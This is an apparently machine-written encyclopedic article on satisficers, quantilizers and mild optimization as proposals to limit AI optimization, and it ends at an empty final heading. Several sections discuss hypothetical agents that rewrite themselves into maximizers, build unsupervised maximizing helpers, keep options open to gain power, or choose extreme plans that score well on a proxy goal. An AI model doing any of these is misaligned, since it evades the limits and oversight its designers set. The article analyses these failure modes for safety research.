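# Satisficers and quantilizers: proposals to limit optimization in AI

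## What satisficing means, and why it was proposed for AI

Satisficers and quantilizers are two proposed designs for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that would pursue a goal without optimizing for it as much as possible. A satisficer accepts any course of action that is good enough by some standard. A quantilizer picks at random among the better actions in a set of ordinary ones. Both are alternatives to the maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a numerical score of how good an outcome is, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, took up these ideas because a powerful maximizer with a slightly wrong goal could do great damage. Satisficing is much older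 than quantilizing and comes from economics, where it addressed a different problem.

### Simon's searcher

Mid-twentieth-century economic theory assumed that people clearly know their options, rank the outcomes consistently and can compute which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people make, or could make, such computations when a choice is at all complex. He replaced the full ranking with a threshold between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. Someone selling a house, for example, might regard $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

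Simon pointed out that although the seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The search ends with the first offer above the aspiration level. That level can rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so a seller who has asked too much will eventually find a buyer. Searching this way can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried a similar procedure on two middle-game chess positions, where the next sixteen moves allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By looking for a clearly good move rather than the best one, he cut the number of lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each position. He introduced the word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in 1956.

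Simon also noted that when several options are good enough, it is very hard to predict which one the searcher will take unless a theory predicts the order in which the searcher will examine them. This hardly matters for a chess player with two ways to force checkmate.

Machine-learning researchers still use the idea in Simon's sense. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The program stays with options whose average reward so far meets a set level, and when none does, it favors those it has tried less. If the level lies between the true average rewards of the best and second-best options, only the best option meets it, so satisficing and optimizing favor the same option. If no option can meet the level, the program never settles on one. Here, as in Simon's work, finding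 the best option is desirable, and satisficing is a way to cope with the difficulty of finding it.

### Why alignment researchers borrowed the idea

In alignment the best option is the one to worry about. Write U for the utility that the designers give an AI system. For an action a with possible outcomes s, the expected utility is

E[U | a] = Σ P(s | a) × U(s),

where P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if the agent takes action a. U is a proxy utility: the goal as written down, which may omit things the designers care about. Let V stand for the true utility, which omits nothing, and c for the hidden cost, the harm that an action does by the true standard and that U does not count. In the simplest case V = U − c. The example in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market. Its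 utility counts the winnings and takes no account of whether its trades cause a crash.

A made-up example shows why strong optimization makes this worse. Suppose there are 1,000 possible trading plans. 999 of them earn between 1 and 10 units and do no hidden harm, while the last earns 100 units by setting off a crash with a hidden cost of 10,000. A weak optimizer that examines twenty plans at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the ruinous one, while a maximizer that examines all of them always chooses it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary cases tends to stop tracking it when someone pushes the measure to extremes.

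Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, argued that such plans score highest because of a systematic tendency, not just bad luck. Bill Hibbard had proposed training AI systems to make people smile, and Yudkowsky objected that the highest-scoring result would be a universe full of microscopic smiley faces. If the score counts smiles regardless of size, making each one as small as possible fits in the most. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. This can happen even if the machine has no malice and misunderstands nothing. Yudkowsky presents the general claim as a hypothesis, and how often this would happen with realistic goals is an empirical question.

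An agent that did not have to choose the top-ranked option might avoid these problems. Taylor and colleagues (2016) trace the suggestion to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that designers build agents to satisfice expected reward, in Simon's sense, instead of maximizing it. Bostrom's proposal uses satisficing for a different purpose than Simon did. Simon's searcher stops early because it cannot find the maximum or because finding it would take too many resources. Bostrom's AI system may be able to find the maximum, but its designers would prefer that it not act on it. MIRI expected that agents looking for good strategies rather than the best ones would find fewer extraordinary ones, which would reduce the benefits of very capable AI along with the risks.

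### Three agents with one name

"Satisficer" can mean three different kinds of agent. A stopping searcher, like Simon's house seller, considers options in turn and takes the first that is good enough. A capped maximizer has a utility function that stops rising at some point, but it still takes the action with the highest expected utility. A threshold agent accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level and has no preference among those actions. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) uses "satisficer" without a qualifier to mean the threshold agent, as does MIRI.

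Armstrong's illustration is an agent that gets one unit of utility per paperclip and has a target of 9. As a threshold agent, it is satisfied once it is 90 percent sure that it has built ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A commenter on the post pointed out that this agent would also accept a gamble with a 10^-100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected yield is 10 paperclips, which is over the target, but it will almost certainly produce none. A capped maximizer uses min(n, 9) as its utility, where n is the number of paperclips, so paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing. For that agent, the gamble has an expected utility of 9 × 10^-100, which is practically zero.

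The table sets the two plans beside two more with invented figures. Each plan yields nothing if it fails.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Reaches the threshold of 9? | Expected capped utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paperclips, probability 0.9 | 9 | Yes | 8.1 |
| Ten paperclips, probability 0.999 | 9.99 | Yes | 8.991 |
| A million paperclips, probability 0.999999 | 999,999 | Yes | 8.999991 |
| 10^101 paperclips, probability 10^-100 | 10 | Yes | 9 × 10^-100 |

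The threshold agent accepts all four plans. The capped maximizer sensibly rejects the gamble, but it picks the million-paperclip plan from the other three because that plan is the least likely to end with fewer than nine paperclips. An ordinary, uncapped maximizer also picks that plan.

Another commenter objected that Armstrong had set the problem up badly, and that satisfaction belongs inside the agent's utility function. Armstrong replied that such an agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility, and that the remaining disagreement was about words. He was right about the definitions, but the choice between the two designs still matters for safety because they go wrong in different ways. A capped maximizer has a reason to go to extremes, while a threshold agent has no reason either to do so or to avoid it.

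### Why a cap does not limit effort

The simplest cap is a utility function that takes only the values 0 and 1. In the wiki article *Mild optimization*, the task is to paint one car pink. The utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a thousand pink cars score no better than one. But the agent can never be entirely certain of the result, so it maximizes the probability that at least one car is pink. Suppose that painting a car and checking it gives a probability of 0.999, and that painting a few spare cars and posting a guard over them raises this to 0.9999. Expected utility then goes up by 0.0009, and nothing in the utility function counts against the spare cars or the guard, so the agent does the extra work. The same reasoning applies to the next decimal place. As long as using a little more energy always makes success a little more certain, the agent has a reason to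 use all the energy it can reach.

Bostrom made the same argument about a goal of making at least a million paperclips, in a passage that the philosopher John Danaher quotes in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Bostrom argued that a sensible agent could never be certain it had made enough, because its only evidence is what it perceives, and perception can mislead. It would therefore keep making paperclips in case it had miscounted, and might build an enormous computer to look for obscure ways it could have failed. Danaher was unsure what to make of this. Bostrom's replies to his critics rest on many remote possibilities, and Danaher found it hard to say what standard of plausibility to apply to the behavior of a machine far more capable than any in existence.

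The doubt is reasonable, because the argument assumes that effort carries no penalty, and designers could try to change that. If the utility function penalized energy use, the agent would stop once the penalty outweighed the benefit of a slightly higher probability of success. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading group notes on Bostrom's book, mentions related remedies, such as short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill, which make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive. But any penalty for effort needs a measure of effort, and that measure is another proxy. Yudkowsky imagines an agent with orders to fill a cauldron and to move no more than 50 kilograms of material in total. It keeps its own movements under the limit by building other machines, which flood the workplace.

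### What a threshold leaves open

A threshold on expected utility improves on the cap by removing the agent's incentive to make success ever more certain. If the car-painting agent may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it can paint one car and stop, and it gains nothing by doing more. But the threshold only sets a minimum for how well a plan must work and doesn't limit how extreme the plan may be. The agent may therefore also choose a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success, whatever that plan does to the neighborhood.

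Simon's 1955 account left open which of the permitted plans an agent will carry out, an omission that was harmless there but is not in AI. Buyers decide the order in which offers reach a house seller, whereas the order in which an AI system considers plans depends on how its planning process generates ideas. Taylor and colleagues grant that satisficing would work well if the system came upon easy strategies before extreme ones, but they describe a case where it does not. A clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9 percent probability of success. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible. That strategy may well meet the 99.9 percent requirement, in which case the system stops searching. They add that Bostrom acknowledges this flaw.

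An extreme plan can also come first for a systematic reason. Yudkowsky points out that a large system reaches its decisions in many steps, and a single step that ranks candidates and forwards only the top one is enough to bring extreme plans back. His example is a subroutine that suggests plans while trying to minimize its own use of disk space. If flooding the room happens to be the shorter plan to write down, the subroutine suggests it, and the plan meets the threshold applied afterwards. The acceptable plans may also include one in which the agent turns itself into a maximizer, the possibility that gave Armstrong's post its title.

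None of these arguments establishes how likely a threshold agent would be to choose an extreme plan. An agent whose planner happened to consider ordinary plans first would behave well for as long as that continued, but the threshold would contribute very little to its good behavior, which would come from the planner.

### Mild optimization and low impact

The designers wanted a broader property called mild optimization, which some writers call soft optimization. It means pursuing a goal without searching for ever more extreme ways to score higher on it. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that would "not try so hard". It would use enough resources to achieve its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, and its plans would be clever but not as clever as possible. They observed that many AI systems in 2016 were mild optimizers only because they lacked resources and ability, and that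 this would be harder to rely on as the systems improved.

Engineers already limit optimization in some crude ways. Programmers limit how many moves ahead a computer opponent may search, so that people can enjoy playing against it. Machine learning engineers often stop training early, before a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Neither method provides a general account of how strongly a system is optimizing. Taylor and colleagues note that without a way to measure optimization, it is unclear how to penalize too much of it.

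Mild optimization differs from low impact, which concerns side effects. A low-impact agent told to paint a car changes as little else as it can, but it may try extremely hard to do so. One way to measure impact is to compare what would happen if the agent acted with what would happen if it did nothing. Taylor and colleagues apply this measure to an AI that builds a house for someone. Living in the house would change the owner's life and the local economy. Those changes count as impact, so the agent might get a better score by building the house and then keeping the owner out. The impact measure is a proxy, and it fails under strong optimization as other proxies do.

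A mild optimizer would be less likely to exploit the flaws in such a measure. But a plan that takes little effort can still have enormous consequences, so *Mild optimization* recommends building both properties into the same agent. The article also raises a harder problem, which is that the easiest way for a sufficiently capable agent to get a job done may be to build a second machine that optimizes as hard as it can.

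## Why a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer

A satisficer may be able to meet its target by rewriting its own decision rule to become a maximizer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to improve itself would find this an extremely easy way to reach its target. He concluded that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless someone finds a very reliable way to forbid the switch.

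### The argument and its premises

Armstrong compares two agents that have the same utility function U and the same abilities. At some decisions the satisficer will take an action that is merely good enough where the maximizer would take a better one. It follows that

E[U | a U-maximizer exists] ≥ E[U | an otherwise equal U-satisficer exists].

A commenter doubted this because a satisficer can be more cautious than a maximizer. A maximizer would buy a lottery ticket that is worth more on average than it costs, but a satisficer might decline it. Armstrong replied that this caution makes the satisficer worse at securing expected utility.

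His other premise is that self-modification is easy. Suppose the satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would reach its target. It could carry out the strategy, or it could turn itself into a maximizer and leave the work to that agent. If the program already calculates the expected utility of its options, the change might be as small as replacing "take one that is good enough" with "take the best". The satisficer can choose this without knowing what the maximizer will do, as long as it estimates that the expected utility of becoming one reaches the target. If any available plan reaches the target, the best one does too.

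Together these premises make the switch an acceptable move and often an easy one. They don't yet make it necessary.

### A game show where switching is the only way

One of the commenters on Armstrong's post invented a case in which the satisficer has to switch. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, he offers her 10. Sally knows all this beforehand. She also knows that after winning the toss she will accept the 9, because 9 meets her target. Her expected winnings before the toss are therefore

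½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is too low. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and could expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Remaining a satisficer misses the target and becoming a maximizer meets it, so Sally rewrites herself before the coin is in the air.

The definition of a threshold agent allows Sally to take either prize, since both reach her target and she has no preference between them. But if she holds out for the 10 with probability p, her expected winnings are 8.5 + 0.5p. These reach 9 only when p = 1, so she must be certain to hold out for the 10, as a maximizer would.

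The case depends on a demanding target, since 9 is the most that any strategy can expect to win in this game. With a target of 8.5 or less, Sally could stay as she was. It also depends on her making each decision separately. Some decision theorists favor an "updateless" agent, which picks the best policy for the whole situation in advance and then follows it. An updateless Sally would adopt the policy of refusing the 9 and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this to mean that an updateless satisficer already behaves like a maximizer in many situations. He added that one with limited computing power might still rewrite itself as a precaution, because it could not be sure of working out every policy in advance. Another commenter thought the likeness was only partial, because an updateless satisficer can still use its original tie-breaking rule to choose among policies that reach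 the target, which a maximizer would not do.

### Where the premises fail

Most satisficers are not in Sally's position. Several commenters pointed out that a satisficer that expects to reach its target without changing its code may become a maximizer but has no reason to prefer it, because it places no value on the additional expected utility. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would be enough to reach the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not be. This is true of an agent that is still short of its target, but one reply noted that such an agent could make the decisions a maximizer would make until it reached the target. Rewriting its code is necessary only if the agent, like Sally, can foresee that it will later settle for too little.

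A capped maximizer is already a maximizer, so the argument does not apply to it. It also has no general reason to remove its cap, since an uncapped successor would accept long-shot gambles that the capped agent rejects.

Armstrong himself made one exception. The inequality can fail if other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers and can tell which agents are maximizers. A commenter suggested more broadly that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world, since the attempt would provoke opposition and could end in defeat, while modest demands would be more likely to succeed. But a maximizer that expected defeat would have the same reason for restraint, and neither agent would have that reason once it was strong enough to win.

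### The deeper fault: undefined behavior

In 2015 Armstrong changed his diagnosis, writing that the real problem with satisficers is that their behavior is undefined, not that they "want" to become maximizers. People imagine an agent that does the minimum required to reach its goal, but the definition doesn't specify what "minimum required" means.

His example is an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button within the next minute to make one paperclip. Its utility function behaves strangely at very large numbers. The formula changes after 10^100 paperclips, and after 10^10000 the agent also gains utility from human frowns. This doesn't matter if the agent presses the button and stops, but it could matter a great deal if the agent first turns itself into a maximizer of the same function. It may do so, because the maximizer would press the button too.

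The agent could also meet its target in many other ways. It could become a maximizer of some unrelated function v, since in general an agent that maximizes either v or −v will press the button. It could send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. It could also rewrite itself as a dedicated button-presser, which is closer to what its designers had in mind. Armstrong concluded that if designers want a satisficer to show restraint, they have to build it in deliberately.

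The later argument is easier to defend than the original because it only requires that becoming a maximizer be one of the permitted routes to the target, not the easiest one. But it is of little use for prediction, because it doesn't specify which permitted route a given satisficer would take.

### Successors and helpers

In alignment research, an agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of keeping its way of making decisions, and reflectively stable if it would not replace it or build a successor that decides differently. According to *Reflective stability*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, a satisficer is reflectively consistent because it will approve of building another satisficer. It is not reflectively stable, because it may also approve of building a maximizer if it expects the results to be good enough. Stability does not show that an agent is safe, since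 a paperclip maximizer is also stable: it tries to build only other paperclip maximizers.

Armstrong argues that satisficers are not even reflectively consistent, because they sometimes prefer to become maximizers. The game show supports him in that one case, since Sally cannot approve of staying as she is. A satisficer that can reach its target without changing itself fits Arbital's description of an agent that accepts both its present design and others.

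The lack of stability matters even if designers prevent an agent from editing its own code, because the agent could still build a maximizing helper. A commenter on the 2011 post considered this the real problem. Once the satisficer has what it needs, it stops, but the helper may carry on without supervision. Anyone inspecting the satisficer's code would still find a satisficer. A rule against building maximizers would not cover every dangerous helper. Another commenter gave the example of a self-copying paperclip machine that is nowhere near a maximizer but still extremely dangerous. Armstrong agreed that it is very tricky to write a rule against creating a maximizer "or something similar".

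### Agents that aim for a range

If the problem is that a satisficer's threshold sets no upper limit on expected utility, designers might add one. Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) examines this idea through a range-seeking agent, which tries to keep its expected utility between two bounds. The bounds apply to the average over all possible outcomes, not to each outcome. An agent that tried to keep each outcome within the range would be a maximizer with an unusual utility function.

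In Armstrong's example, three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action, picked at random with equal probability, becomes unavailable, and the agent chooses between the other two. It can face three pairs, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible policies if it doesn't randomize.

| Choice from 0 and 5 | Choice from 5 and 10 | Choice from 0 and 10 | Expected utility | Between 4 and 6? |
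|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | No |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | No |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 | No |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 | No |

The last row shows what a maximizer of U would do, and its average is above the accepted range. The two acceptable policies are cyclic. One chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, and the other reverses all three choices. No ranking of the three actions produces these choices, so no expected-utility maximizer would need to make them. Choosing at random also averages 5, so it is acceptable too. A maximizer would accept random choice only if it were indifferent among all eight policies, but this agent rejects six of them.

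Between two policies, a maximizer prefers the one with higher expected utility. If the other policy reaches a satisficer's threshold, the preferred one does too, so a satisficer can always accept the maximizer's choice. A range-seeking agent cannot always accept it, because the higher value may lie above the upper bound.

That falls short of stability. In the example, the agent could wait to see which action is missing, take the 5 whenever it is available, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. It would then have no need to rewrite itself. But if the three utilities were 0, 4 and 11, an agent left with 0 and 4 could not get above 4, and it would prefer to have committed beforehand to a circular policy. Armstrong described the design as highly unstable and likely to turn quickly into something else. The agent may also avoid information. For example, if it wants to remain about 50 percent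 confident of something, it has a reason not to watch a video that would settle the matter.

The more serious weakness is that an upper bound on expected utility does not limit what the agent does. Suppose an extreme plan has an expected utility of 10 and a useless one has an expected utility of 0. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, its expected utility is 5, well inside the range, but it has a 50 percent chance of carrying out the extreme plan. Armstrong acknowledged that the design permits such mixtures and judged it no real improvement on the satisficer. A commenter proposed limiting the variance as well, which would rule out the coin toss. But the agent could still carry out an extreme plan to make a million paperclips and then destroy nearly all of them, which would keep its expected utility inside the range with almost no variance.

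### Agents that are nearly optimal

Self-modification can also make an agent worse at its task. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues proved that the option to self-modify does not harm a perfect maximizer that foresees the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that fall slightly short of perfection.

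In their model, the agent chooses two things at every step: an action and the policy that it will use at the next step. Each step gives it a utility between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the value of utility by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so the most it can collect is 1/(1 − γ). It begins as an ε-optimizer, which means that its expected discounted utility, as judged at the first step, is within ε of the best possible. The theorem concerns the value that the agent can still collect from step t onward. Compared with putting the original policy back in charge, the expected loss at that point is at most

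min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

In the proof, a loss of δ at step t is discounted to γ^(t−1) × δ at the first step. The total discounted loss cannot exceed ε, so δ cannot exceed ε/γ^(t−1). The loss also cannot exceed the total reward available.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit passes 0.1 at step 23 and reaches its cap of 10 at step 67. Tětek and colleagues also constructed an agent that comes close to the limit. At each step it can take a useful action worth 1 or a useless one worth 0, and its policies follow one another in a fixed sequence. With the same numbers, the agent can take the useful action for 66 steps and the useless one forever after, and the loss measured from the first step is still less than 0.01.

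The theorem describes a worst case and does not imply that real agents would deteriorate so fast, or at all. The model allows the agent to rewrite itself in any way at any time, gives it no reward or penalty for doing so, and includes no human who could correct it. Much of the result comes from discounting, which gives later losses little weight. A program that never changed its code but counted its steps and stopped working after the 66th would look just as good at the start. Other imperfections are less harmful in this model. If an agent optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function, its losses do not grow over time.

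An ε-optimizer accepts any result within ε of the best attainable one, while a threshold satisficer accepts any result that meets a fixed level, which may be far below the best. The theorem concerns ε-optimizers and describes a change toward worse performance, so it is not evidence that satisficers become maximizers. It is relevant because an agent willing to accept slightly worse results may also accept a successor that produces them.

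### Seeking power without maximizing

A satisficer might be dangerous even if it never changed its code or built a helper. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, studied satisficers that choose at random among all options above a threshold, and asked how often they favor actions that keep more outcomes within reach. In a simplified game of Pac-Man, the agent can die at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. With a threshold of 3, the satisficer is certain to survive under two of the assignments and has an even chance under the other four, so none of them favors death. More generally, they proved that when one set of outcomes contains several copies of another, most reassignments of utility that favor either set favor the larger. The result covers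 many other decision rules, including one that minimizes utility. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replied that their extension of this result to advanced trained agents is a conjecture that goes well beyond what they proved. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objected to the counting itself, in an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues about optimal agents. An agent acts on the utilities it has, so the number of ways to rearrange them is a poor guide to what it will do. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, but having many harmful options does not make a decent person likely to take any of them. Thorstad also imagined replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents should then choose to enter it.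 This is a good objection to using such theorems as forecasts, since designers do not choose utility functions by shuffling them. The 2022 theorem still undermines the hope that a threshold alone would remove the tendency to keep options open, because it applies to satisficers as well as maximizers.

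## How a quantilizer chooses, and what its guarantee covers

A quantilizer chooses only among plans that a trusted source might have carried out, whereas a threshold agent may carry out any plan that scores well enough, however strange. If the source would rarely choose a plan, the quantilizer will also choose it fairly rarely. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the design in 2015 and published a paper on it in 2016. It has a mathematical guarantee about harms that the designers failed to foresee. *Quantilization*, an entry on the online discussion forum LessWrong, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

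### Sampling from the top of a distribution

The designers supply a proxy utility U, a base distribution D and a fraction q between 0 and 1. D gives the probability with which the trusted source, such as a person, would take each action. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and works down from the best until the actions it has passed account for a fraction q of D's probability. It discards the rest. Then it picks at random from what remains, in the proportions that D sets. The probability of each action above the cut is therefore

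Q(a) = D(a)/q,

and every action below the cut has a probability of zero. If an action straddles the cut, the quantilizer keeps only the part of its probability needed to bring the total to 1.

With q = 1, the agent discards nothing and imitates D. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that D gives any probability. The fraction q is a share of probability, not of the number of actions, so a million bizarre plans with a combined probability of 0.1 percent count for less than one ordinary plan with a probability of 1 percent.

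An invented example shows the effect of q. D assigns a probability of 90 percent to ordinary plans with a U of 10, 9.9 percent to good plans with a U of 20, and 0.1 percent to one extreme plan with a U of 100 and a hidden cost of 500. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps only the good plans and the extreme one. Their probabilities grow tenfold, to 99 percent and 1 percent.

| Rule | Chance of the extreme plan | Expected U | Expected hidden cost | Expected V |
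|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate D (q = 1) | 0.1% | 11.08 | 0.5 | 10.58 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.1 | 1% | 20.8 | 5 | 15.8 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.01 | 10% | 28 | 50 | −22 |
| Maximize U | 100% | 100 | 500 | −400 |

U rises at every step down the table, while the true utility V rises once and then falls sharply. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example of a language model with three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49 percent each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2 percent and an acceptability of 0.4, but a flawed reward formula ranks it slightly above the others. A maximizer of that reward always produces this worst output. A quantilizer with q = 0.51 would keep the best and worst outputs, raising average acceptability from the original model's 0.74 to 0.88.

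### The limit on hidden cost

In the table, the hidden cost at q = 0.1 is ten times D's, and at q = 0.01 it is a hundred times D's. It can never grow faster than that. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by the hidden cost c(a), which is never negative, and adding up over all actions gives

E[c | Q] = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) × c(a)/q = E[c | D]/q.

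The proof holds even if no one knows what the hidden harm is or which actions cause it. MIRI gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by spreading some other fatal disease. If that plan has a probability of one in a billion under D, the chance that a 0.01-quantilizer will choose it is at most one in ten million, however highly it scores on U. But the guarantee is weaker when harmful actions are more likely under D. If people cause some serious harm once in a thousand decisions, the same quantilizer could cause it once in ten.

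The limit also applies to good plans. If a human researcher had a one-in-a-million chance of finding a cure for cancer, a 0.01-quantilizer's chance would be at most one in 10,000. The design therefore suits tasks that people already do fairly well and sometimes do very well, and is much less suited to tasks that need something people would almost never do.

### Why no other rule earns more under the same limit

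Taylor proved that no other rule can keep the hidden cost equally low and achieve higher expected U. Suppose a rule P has an expected cost of at most 1/q times D's for every possible cost function. One such function assigns a cost of 1 to a single action a and 0 to all the others. Under that function, D's expected cost is D(a) and P's is P(a), so P(a) cannot exceed D(a)/q. The same argument applies to every action.

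The remaining problem is to maximize expected U without raising any action's probability above D(a)/q. The solution is to give the highest-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then do the same for the next, and stop when the total reaches 1. If a rule gives probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its limit, moving probability from the worse to the better increases expected U. This procedure uses exactly the best fraction q of D, which is what a quantilizer does. In the invented case with q = 0.1, the limits are 1 percent for the extreme plan and 99 percent for the good plans, which leaves nothing for the ordinary ones.

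The result applies to U, not V. Always choosing a good plan would give a V of 20, higher than the quantilizer's 15.8, but selecting that rule requires knowing that the extreme plan has a hidden cost.

### Caution about an unknown error, and the choice of q

Taylor later gave a second interpretation, in which U is an estimate of V that is fairly accurate on average over D. The designers know only that U overstates V by no more than some amount k on that average. An imagined adversary, who knows the agent's rule, then arranges the errors to do as much damage as possible. The best attack is to put all the hidden cost on the action whose probability the rule has multiplied the most. Against a q-quantilizer this costs at most k/q, so

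E[V | Q] ≥ E[U | Q] − k/q.

For some value of q, quantilizing gives the highest guaranteed V of any rule. Taylor added that if this guaranteed V is below zero, the agent should do nothing. The invented case already uses the adversary's best attack on the maximizer. If k = 0.5 and D takes an extreme plan once in a thousand decisions, the plan's hidden cost can be at most 0.5/0.001 = 500.

The formula also shows how the best q depends on the designers' trust in U. With these plans, q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee when k is between 0.08 and 1.08. If k is larger, imitating D is safer. If k is smaller, the adversary can do so little harm that the agent should take the extreme plan.

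Designers are unlikely to know k that precisely, and Armstrong described two ways to get q wrong. If q is too large, the agent keeps too many mediocre actions. In the invented example, raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers V from 15.8 to 11.16. If q is too small, most or all of the remaining actions may be harmful. In the example, V falls below zero once q is less than 0.021. Armstrong also pointed out that no value of q will help if every high-scoring action is harmful, because the designers have then chosen a terrible U.

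Armstrong suggested a variant that chooses among actions whose U is within some percentage of the maximum. This would exclude mediocre actions more reliably, but he recognized that it was more likely to leave only harmful ones. In the invented case, the only plan within 10 percent of the maximum is the extreme one. He proposed ensuring that a safe plan scores close to the maximum. Designers could cap the utility at one paperclip and leave the agent the tools to make one, so that many harmless plans would come near the cap. This would rely on the designers' judgment that the tools were enough.

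The agent has to pick at random because the analysis models error pessimistically, as the work of an adversary. If designers knew how the errors in U were distributed, they could calculate which rank is best and have the agent always take the action at that rank. But small mistakes about the distribution can greatly change which rank is best, and designers who do not know what their goal leaves out are unlikely to estimate the distribution well.

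### When hidden effects can also be good

So far the hidden effects have only been harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyzed cases where an action can also do good that U does not count. Specification-gaming means scoring well on a stated goal in a way its designers did not intend. If h is the hidden effect, then V = U + h, and h is negative when the effect is harmful. The average of h over D is at least −k. The best rule then depends on how large the hidden effects can be.

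| Hidden effect h | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed V |
|---|---|---|
| Never above B, but can be any amount of harm | Quantilizing, with q = 1 in some cases | E[U given Q] − k/q − B(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −L, but can be any amount of benefit | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | max U − L, or E[U given D] − k |
| Unlimited in both directions | Imitating | E[U given D] − k |

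When B = 0, the first row is Taylor's result. Even small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee, because benefits elsewhere in D can offset a larger harm in one action without changing the average. In the invented case with k = 0.5 and B = 1, the guarantee for q = 0.1 drops from 15.8 to 6.8, while imitating D still guarantees 10.58.

If hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, any departure from D removes the guarantee. A rule that differs from D must take some action more often and another less often. An adversary can attach a huge harm to the first and a huge benefit to the second, so that they cancel out under D but not under the rule. Imitation is safe here only in the sense that its hidden effects match, on average, those of the people it copies.

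Carey also showed that some other ways of combining imitation with optimization have no guarantee, even when hidden effects can only be harmful. For example, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of its score and its similarity to human behavior usually settles on one action. If the range of actions is continuous, each one has zero probability under D, so nothing limits the harm that the chosen action may do.

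Taylor had raised a related worry that ordinary acts may have enormous effects, good or bad. Catching an earlier train, for example, changes whom a person meets, and the effects may keep spreading. If most ordinary acts are like this, D's expected harm is very high, but an equally high expected benefit cancels it. A quantilizer may keep most of the harm and lose the benefit. Suppose that half of the ordinary acts have a hidden effect of +1,000 and half have one of −1,000. If U happens to rank the harmful half higher, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only harmful acts. The bound on expected harm still holds, but it gives no protection because it allows up to 500/0.5 = 1,000, which is as much harm as these acts cause.

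This would require a systematic connection between U and the hidden harm. If the two were unrelated, the good and bad effects would still cancel out on average among the acts the quantilizer kept. Carey's theorem shows that designers cannot rule out such a connection just by observing D, but it does not show that such connections are common. The assumption that hidden effects are only harmful is easier to defend for a narrow task whose effects soon fade than for an agent acting freely in the world.

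### Repeated decisions

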